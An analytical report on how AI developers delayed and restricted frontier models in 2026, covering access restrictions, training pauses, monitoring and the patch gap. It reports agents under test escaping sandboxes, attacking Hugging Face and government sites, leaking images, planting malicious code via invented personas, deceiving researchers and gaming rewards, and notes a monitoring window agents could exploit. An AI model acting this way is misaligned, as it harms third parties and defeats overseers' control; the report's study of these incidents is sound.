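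The group could use the model but did not obtain its parameters. This makes the episode less serious than a theft, because Anthropic can cut off unauthorised users once it notices them and examine what they did, but it could never recall a stolen copy. Still, amateurs got in by guessing, which suggests that in April Anthropic was guarding the model much less carefully than its warnings implied. The later products that return only fixes and alerts reduce the risk of unauthorised access, because fewer people need to use the model directly.

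### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power

Some people doubted that safety was the real reason for the restriction. Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in April. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and critics had made the same complaint about GPT-2. Stratechery sympathises with the cynics, especially because Anthropic began selling a version of the model two months later, but accepts that the cautious roll-out may have been justified. In its view, Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, which also suit the business.

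The case that the danger was invented is weak. In 2019 OpenAI could only guess what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws through its work with Mythos Preview, and the AI Security Institute had tested that model independently. Simon Willison, a software developer with no stake in Anthropic's sales, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). OpenAI was also running its own restricted programme for cyber defenders within weeks of Altman's remark.

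Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI gave investors another explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely. OpenAI was not a neutral source, but the explanation is plausible. Mythos Preview cost participants two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5 did in June, which may mean it was expensive to run. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and made any extension depend on capacity. A company also loses less by waiting if it expects cheaper chips within months and its rivals are a little behind.

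Anthropic's continued restriction on hacking functions since June looks like a genuine safety measure rather than a response to a shortage of computing power. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so refusing a customer Mythos while selling it Fable saves no computing power. Over the preceding nine weeks, either scarce chips or missing safeguards would have led Anthropic to hold back, so outsiders can't tell how long it would have waited if it had had plenty of computing power.

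## Delays by OpenAI and Anthropic, July to December 2026

Restricted access protects the public from outsiders who might misuse a model, but in July 2026, models under test attacked real computer systems without any malicious user asking them to. OpenAI and Anthropic then began delaying training as well as releases.

### Accidents during cyber tests

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face and shut the swarm down. It disclosed the incident the next day. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing, in a walled-off environment for testing unreleased models (a sandbox). Thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

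OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test took unauthorized actions online. These included several cyber-attacks, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some incidents, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two American cases. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for government data but gathered only public information. In the other case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The department found no evidence of impact on its website or databases, and the commission said the agents had accessed nothing confidential.

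The known harm includes break-ins at companies, cyber-attacks that affected government websites, and a leak of private images. This harm is far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe. The accidents were alarming because OpenAI did not notice its agents leaving a sealed environment until the agents were already attacking another company.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

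AISI reported another incident on 4 August. In a July test, it had deliberately given models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

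Models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments that summer, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Better containment would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents, and perhaps OpenAI's, but it would not have changed how the models behaved once they reached real systems. Anthropic found two faults in its models' behaviour. The first was motivated reasoning. The models had been told at the start that everything was simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that it was real. The second was recklessness, as they were willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, a safety group OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents had been seeking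 a higher score and were not following a longer-term scheme.

Anthropic suspected that models learn such behaviour in reinforcement learning when they can earn rewards by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 of its own environments (sets of tasks with a reward attached) in which it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Anthropic doesn't think cheating explains all such behaviour, but the experiment shows why both companies looked at training.

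### OpenAI's first pause and the launch of Astra

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, which halted some of Astra's training. The public learned of this pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

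OpenAI dates its first stoppages to the days right after the attack, about a week before the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. The statement therefore cannot have prompted those stoppages, though some people in the industry credited it for the pause.

The 7 August warning about Astra had a separate cause, the model's test results. OpenAI responded by pausing all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Work that already met them continued, so Astra's development slowed but did not stop. A significant number of tasks were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August. If OpenAI stopped that run on the day it discovered the attack, the hold lasted 39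 days. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold into September.

OpenAI spent much of the time on monitoring. Before July, it had monitored mainly the activities it considered riskiest. In August it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour, and a program can do a lot in that time.

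OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. This is the only figure it has given for the burden of its new safeguards. A company that had a fixed number of chips for running models and monitored all of that work would need 120 units of computing power for every 100 units of work. It would get about 17% less done, which is like losing almost nine weeks a year. The real loss to OpenAI's research is smaller, because the company does not monitor everything and research doesn't depend on computing power alone. Even so, a permanent overhead of this kind could slow OpenAI more than a two-week pause.

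The company also said that security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was shifting resources to safety. Altman wrote in a post quoted by SmarterX, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress."

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra soon. It acknowledged that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and gave new test results as evidence that the safeguards were now good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and, as bait, nearby security systems that a cheating model might try to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol took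 the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed both the test and the training, and Astra may still respond to other kinds of bait.

Astra launched on 3 September, if the launch means the first release outside OpenAI and its testers. That day, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

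The length of OpenAI's delay is harder to estimate because the company never published an earlier launch date. Astra came out 27 days after the warning and 45 days after the discovery of the attack. The delay was very probably shorter than 45 days, because a delay that long would mean Astra was ready for customers on 20 July, and OpenAI was still running its first dangerous-capability tests in August. A delay of two to four weeks seems a reasonable guess.

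### The second pause and the missing GPT-6.1

On 20 September, during a test of information search, another OpenAI agent got around a ban on internet use and found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it was the first unauthorized access that OpenAI had reported since tightening its security in August. Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient. OpenAI conceded that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

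OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and announced a second training pause. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models, meaning that it no longer ran them. This may have been more demanding than the training pause, because researchers inside the company lost the use of their best tools. Customers were less affected. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week between the escape and the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

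Accounts of the pause give different reasons for it. Condon's story links it to the incidents on American government websites, which happened in the summer but which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. OpenAI's technical report links it to the escape of 20 September, and says training would resume once the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more *red-teaming*, in which friendly testers attack the system. The technical report is better evidence of what triggered the pause, although the government incidents must have added to the pressure.

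The full extent of the September incidents is unclear. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

On 23 October, four weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training. In August, OpenAI had added controls to isolate only "higher-risk and untrusted" work from the internet. It adopted the broader rule, which seems obvious in hindsight, only after three months and a second escape.

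In a separate case, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished or nearly finished model, because of its behaviour. When the company announced the delay on 28 September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Gangwar, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

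Later events fit Gangwar's account of a cancellation better than NPR's account of a delay, because OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, rather than GPT-6.1. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had expected to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so its customers waited two to six weeks longer for a better version of Astra.

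The pause in training GPT-6.2 was probably OpenAI's most impressive act of restraint of the year. The model was close to release, the objection was to its behavior rather than its capabilities, and OpenAI's main rival was level or ahead. But GPT-6.2 came out less than four weeks after OpenAI said it had resumed training. Either the company can now fix and finish a flagship model very quickly, or most of GPT-6.2's training was complete before the pause. In both cases, the pause set OpenAI back less than the loss of four weeks of training would suggest.

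### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had also paused some training. After the July incidents, it paused outside organisations' cyber tests of its pre-release models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

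Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, because it stopped only some environments while OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic's new monitoring is stricter in one respect. When it detects a model trying to escape a test, it blocks the attempt before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's system, as described in August, relied on staff to step in afterwards.

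Anthropic had interrupted its work more heavily earlier in the year, before anyone outside the company knew of a problem. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse accidents. It may be right, but it admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments and left those environments in use.

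Outside reviews covered the incidents more than the pauses. Both companies asked METR to review the incidents. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and access to employees who were free to share confidential information. These terms did not require METR to confirm that Anthropic had stopped training as it said, or that it was safe to resume.

AISI did not get to test Anthropic's next release, Claude Mythos 5.1, before it became public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and it had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release. Anthropic said it was working to expand access. The timing was awkward because AISI had exposed the worst behaviour of the previous Mythos only weeks earlier.

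Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but asked for pacing that is predictable and verifiable across the industry. Outsiders could not have checked either company's first pause at the time, because both companies announced them after the main stoppages had ended.

### Three delays that Anthropic disclosed in November

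In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three separate acts of restraint.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's *weights* (the parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's *alignment* (how well it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which adds that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, caused the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

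Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models to customers because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches.

In the third case, Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model and limited what employees could do with it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Johnson's article quotes Amodei on the second and third acts but conflates all three. It opens by saying that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain, so there is nothing yet to release or for staff to use. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) makes the same mistake in its headline but describes the delay correctly in its text. *Anthropic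 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) is correct throughout. A delay in pretraining will probably postpone the release too, which may explain the mistake.

Amodei gave dates and a minimum length only for the pretraining delay. When describing the other two acts, he did not name the models or say how long either act lasted, and his description would fit a launch delayed by only three days. Outsiders therefore can't compare these acts with OpenAI's delays or tell whether they mattered.

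Some people were suspicious of the claim that no incident was behind the pretraining delay, because it came just after a weekend when a rumour spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company has not confirmed the rumour and that some experts thought parts of it were exaggerated or mistaken. Amodei said that Anthropic had decided on the delay earlier, and it began in November, so a rumour from the last weekend of that month is weak evidence of a hidden cause.

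Some readers also questioned whether Anthropic had given anything up. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that faking such a public pause would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. Archimedes' worry is reasonable, since developers don't pretrain flagship models continuously and outsiders don't know Anthropic's schedule. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who could find out by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans.

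Anthropic's staff reassignments are better evidence that the company is making a real sacrifice. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. By Amodei's account, it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A move of that size would be hard to make just for show, and it would slow the company's capability work even if pretraining restarted on time.

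Investors were not worried. Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days, and they rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

### The delays side by side

| Delay | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued | Who checked | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on latest models intended for release | Work that passed individual review | METR and Redwood Research reviewed the accident | New isolation and monitoring |
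| OpenAI: largest training run | The attack and Astra's test results | To 28 August, at most 39 days | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | No outside body named | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical rating | 27 days from warning to launch | Work below the new security standard; release | Work that met the standard | AISI and Irregular tested the model | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
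| OpenAI: second training pause | Escape of 20 September | About four weeks, to 23 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Sale of released models | No outside body named | Tighter security, no internet access in frontier training |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour in tests | Apparently permanent | Release | Sale of GPT-6 models | OpenAI's own researchers | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in mid-November |
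| Anthropic: cyber tests | July incidents | Not stated; over by 31 August | Cyber tests of pre-release models | Other work | METR agreed to investigate the incidents | New monitoring and rules for partners |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training | July incidents | Several weeks; longer for some environments | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Other reinforcement learning | METR agreed to investigate the incidents | New monitoring and manual review |
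| Anthropic: next model | No incident; a higher standard | At least six weeks, November to January | Pretraining | Other work, as far as Anthropic has said | No outside body named | Still in force; Anthropic will decide in January |
| Anthropic: general releases | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Not stated | Some launches | Not stated | No outside body named | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic: internal use | Unfinished tests and monitoring | Not stated | Full use of one model by staff | Limited use | No outside body named | Not stated |

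Every delay that has ended was ended by the company that imposed it. Outsiders tested Astra before its launch, but OpenAI made the decision to launch it. Most of OpenAI's delays followed an accident or an alarming test result. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only one that a company says it chose without either. If that is accurate, this delay is the best example of the restraint that safety frameworks are supposed to produce.

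OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's pretraining delay. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, noted that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about that much in the autumn. Anthropic's delay may therefore have put less of its lead at risk than a six-week delay normally would, although neither company had agreed to match the other.

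### Whether progress slowed

Companies can delay many things without slowing the whole field. The best evidence on the speed of progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

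The assessment came after Anthropic's summer pause, so that pause did not bring the company back to its earlier speed. It was unlikely to, because a developer working at twice its old speed has to stop work half the time to return to its old average. OpenAI's training pauses took up about six of the seventeen weeks between the attack on Hugging Face and the middle of November. If its speed had also doubled, it would have made as much progress in the remaining eleven weeks as in twenty-two weeks at the old rate. That calculation exaggerates the effect of the pauses, since much work continued during both of them.

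The delays may have had an effect despite METR's finding, because progress can be faster than last year and still slower than it would have been without any pauses. To measure the difference, researchers would need monthly figures from before, during and after a pause, preferably alongside those of a similar company that did not pause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. This is a sensible precaution for a company that wants AI development to slow down, but it prevents the public from checking how fast development is moving.

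Release dates are a rough second measure. Both companies released new flagship models in September and again in November, despite everything in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, compared with a 2026 median of seven weeks between releases for a leading developer. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 therefore probably slowed OpenAI's flagship line a little, if we leave out GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which came out in between.

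On 22 November, OpenAI (2026) published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, measured on the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

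Loss on one company's code is a narrow measure, and the fact that it fell seven times faster does not mean that models became useful seven times faster. The faster fall is also weak evidence about the effect of OpenAI's pauses, because the stoppages OpenAI described were in reinforcement learning and in running its models. It does show that an earlier stage of development was speeding up during the same year. Only Anthropic's delay is aimed at that stage, and Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. No data can test that estimate until the delayed model exists.

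## What a delay buys and what it costs

Delaying a model's release can make it less dangerous on the day it comes out, even if AI development continues at the same speed. For that to happen, defenders have to find the flaws the model could exploit, write fixes and install them, and the developer has to build safeguards against misuse. Nobody can fix a flaw before someone finds it, and a fix protects a machine only once its owner installs it. All three of the defenders' steps also depend on their having the model, or one nearly as good. If the developer locks the model away, the delay mainly gives the developer time to build safeguards.

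### From a found flaw to an installed fix

Finding security flaws is now quicker than fixing them. Mozilla fixed 22 in Firefox 148 after a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's team wondering whether anyone could keep up with so many at once.

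Writing fixes takes longer, because people have to check each report first. By June Anthropic considered checking, disclosure and repair the bottleneck, and the backlog of open-source flaws it had reported tripled between May and November. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, among the projects that closed their bug programmes because they had more reports than they could handle.

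Installing repairs is the best-measured step. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed to an annual study of data breaches. The records cover flaws that attackers are known to use and that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has publicly listed. In 2025, 35% of the affected installations were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed open with no sign of repair.

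The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held at nine days, and organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year. But the number of affected installations had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. A model that finds more flaws adds to this load, so it can slow the installation of each fix even while it speeds up the earlier steps.

Those are the most urgent flaws, and organisations take much longer over the rest. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* gives a median of 90 days to close a flaw, with some firms fixing half of theirs in a month and others taking nearly a year. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* draws on the same research, which covered over 500 firms, but reports that half the flaws were still open after 159 days. The figures may differ because the two reports treat flaws that were never closed differently. Both figures are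 several years old.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose that fixes are ready on the first day of a delay and that owners repair half of the remaining exposed systems every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is then ½ raised to the power *t*/30. A developer that waits 42 days releases its model when about 38% of systems are still exposed. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards on day 20, attackers can use that model while about 63% of systems are still exposed.

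The head start defenders gain is the shorter of the developer's delay and its rivals' lag. If the delay outlasts the lag by 22 days, the developer loses customers by waiting those extra days without giving defenders any more time before attackers have a comparable model.

The result depends heavily on the 30-day figure, which is an assumption. Qualys found that 35% of the most urgent cases were still open after 28 days, which implies that owners repair half of the remaining cases about every 18 or 19 days. For ordinary flaws, Empirical Security's figure of 159 days may be more accurate.

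| Time to repair half the exposed systems | Exposed after 20 days | Exposed after 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 days (urgent flaws) | 47% | 21% |
| 30 days (the illustration) | 63% | 38% |
| 159 days (ordinary flaws, older data) | 92% | 83% |

A six-week delay helps a great deal if owners treat the fixes as urgent, but hardly at all if they treat them as routine. No realistic delay would protect the 9% of installations that remain vulnerable indefinitely.

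The illustration also makes the optimistic assumption that fixes exist on the first day. If defenders need three weeks to find the flaws and write fixes, a 42-day delay leaves only 21 days for installation, and 62% of systems are still exposed at the end. If a rival released its model on day 20, no one would have installed any fixes yet. Very short delays give the least protection per day, because finding flaws and writing fixes can take up most of the time.

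### Attackers can learn from the fixes

When a maintainer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits by itself. The model also built 8 full attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that source code. Anthropic's public models could also do some of this with their safeguards off.

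By October an open-weight model could also turn security fixes into working exploits. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

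Attackers can learn where to look from defenders' repairs, and models weaker than the one being withheld can use that information. The 38% of systems still exposed on day 42 were at risk throughout the delay. Withholding the newest model reduces that risk only to the extent that it is more capable than what attackers already have.

The case for a head start is much stronger for flaws that attackers find before any fix exists. Abbasi (2026), in *Threat Research Report*, examined the most serious flaws that attackers had used over four years. Half were in use before a fix existed, and manual repair fell behind the attackers in 88% of cases. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) cites Google's estimate that in 2025 the first attack came, on average, seven days before a fix or disclosure. These samples contain only flaws that attackers chose to use, so they are weak evidence about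 the average flaw. Defenders can prevent attacks that come before an update by finding the flaw first, but not by installing updates faster.

Whether that search eventually favours defenders depends on how thorough it is. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes security as having favoured attackers so far, because they need only one gap in a surface too large to defend completely. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders remove each flaw with a probability of 90%, the attacker still finds at least one 64% of the time. At 99%, the figure falls to about 10%. A head start helps most when it lets defenders remove nearly all the flaws, which is more plausible for Firefox, with its paid engineers, than for a volunteer project.

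### Time for safeguards

OpenAI used the weeks before Astra's release to train the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, add protections against misuse and build monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions, according to Axios. Refusals improved a great deal in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. But OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards already on its released products, which it had switched off for the evaluation, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Part of the summer's danger therefore came from where the company applied its safeguards, and a company can correct that without a long delay.

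A rival's release reduces the benefit of new safeguards less than it reduces the head start in patching. Even if criminals can use a careless competitor's model, the safeguards still help keep Astra's own agents from attacking anyone, and OpenAI can build the same protections into its next model.

Open-weight developers have far fewer ways to limit misuse. They give up control over access when they publish the weights, and AISI points out that people with the weights can often reverse a model's trained refusals easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. AISI therefore treats the lag of open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders, which ends when a comparable model without effective safeguards becomes available to anyone.

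### How far behind the open-weight models are

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models about three to seven months behind closed models, depending on the skill and the model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer lag for cyber skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached.

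| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Overall scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Overall scores, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The trend is unclear. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow from 2025 to mid-2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the four months it lists for May. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to tests they can see.

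When an American company delays a release, the lag between American and Chinese release dates also shrinks, which can make Chinese developers look closer than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese developers keep improving their own models for as long as American companies spend on pre-release testing, and that the American companies very likely have far better models internally.

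Even the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag in the table is more than twice as long as a 42-day delay. Open-weight models would not normally cut such a delay short, so the release on day 20 would have to come from a closed rival, most likely an American one. That rival's model would probably have some safeguards that attackers would have to get past first. The lag matters more to a company that hopes to withhold a capability for half a year or longer.

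In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai may have got there sooner. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find flaws, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws. That was slightly above the 83.8% Anthropic had reported for Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 was behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits, which separates the best models much better.

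If Lee and Barry's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the level the closed frontier had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview. The two-week delay was too short to help much with patching, since 72% of systems would still be exposed at the 30-day rate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable cyber models. An open-weight developer cannot keep such a restriction in place after it publishes the weights.

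It can, however, change what the model learns. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed material about cyber-attacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. A small reduction is to be expected if hacking skill comes largely from general skill at coding and reasoning. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Still, the reduction stays in every copy unless someone retrains the model, whereas a delay ends on a fixed date.

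### What defenders lose while they wait

OpenAI made the main case against tight restrictions in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published no more than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company wrote that "attackers will not wait" and argued that criminals don't need the best model to do damage, because mid-tier models already help them and they face old systems whose owners are slow to patch. OpenAI wanted to equip trusted defenders at every level, including small hospitals, school districts and water utilities. Many of these can't run a frontier model, so it planned to reach them through security vendors and government programmes.

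Nobody proposes making defenders wait until the public gets the model, and OpenAI also wanted stricter vetting for riskier capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mostly about how many defenders to admit and how quickly. By September OpenAI was itself restricting Astra's most advanced cyber functions, and it acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate security work. Giving selected defenders early access reduces the harm from a delay, but those left out are still harmed, and they tend to have the fewest engineers. Admitting more of them would reduce that harm but make leaks more likely.

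Defenders waiting for access to a delayed model can use open-weight models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's example is real, but it comes from an AI company with unusually skilled staff, and the repair data fit Papadatos' point better.

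### What attackers already have

A delay does little good if criminals can get an equivalent model elsewhere. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). One security executive told Axios that the model could help attackers move through a network as an elite human would.

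However, calling GLM-5.2 "equivalent" overstates its capabilities. CAISI judged that it probably had the greatest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Attackers had a useful tool, but not the model Anthropic was withholding.

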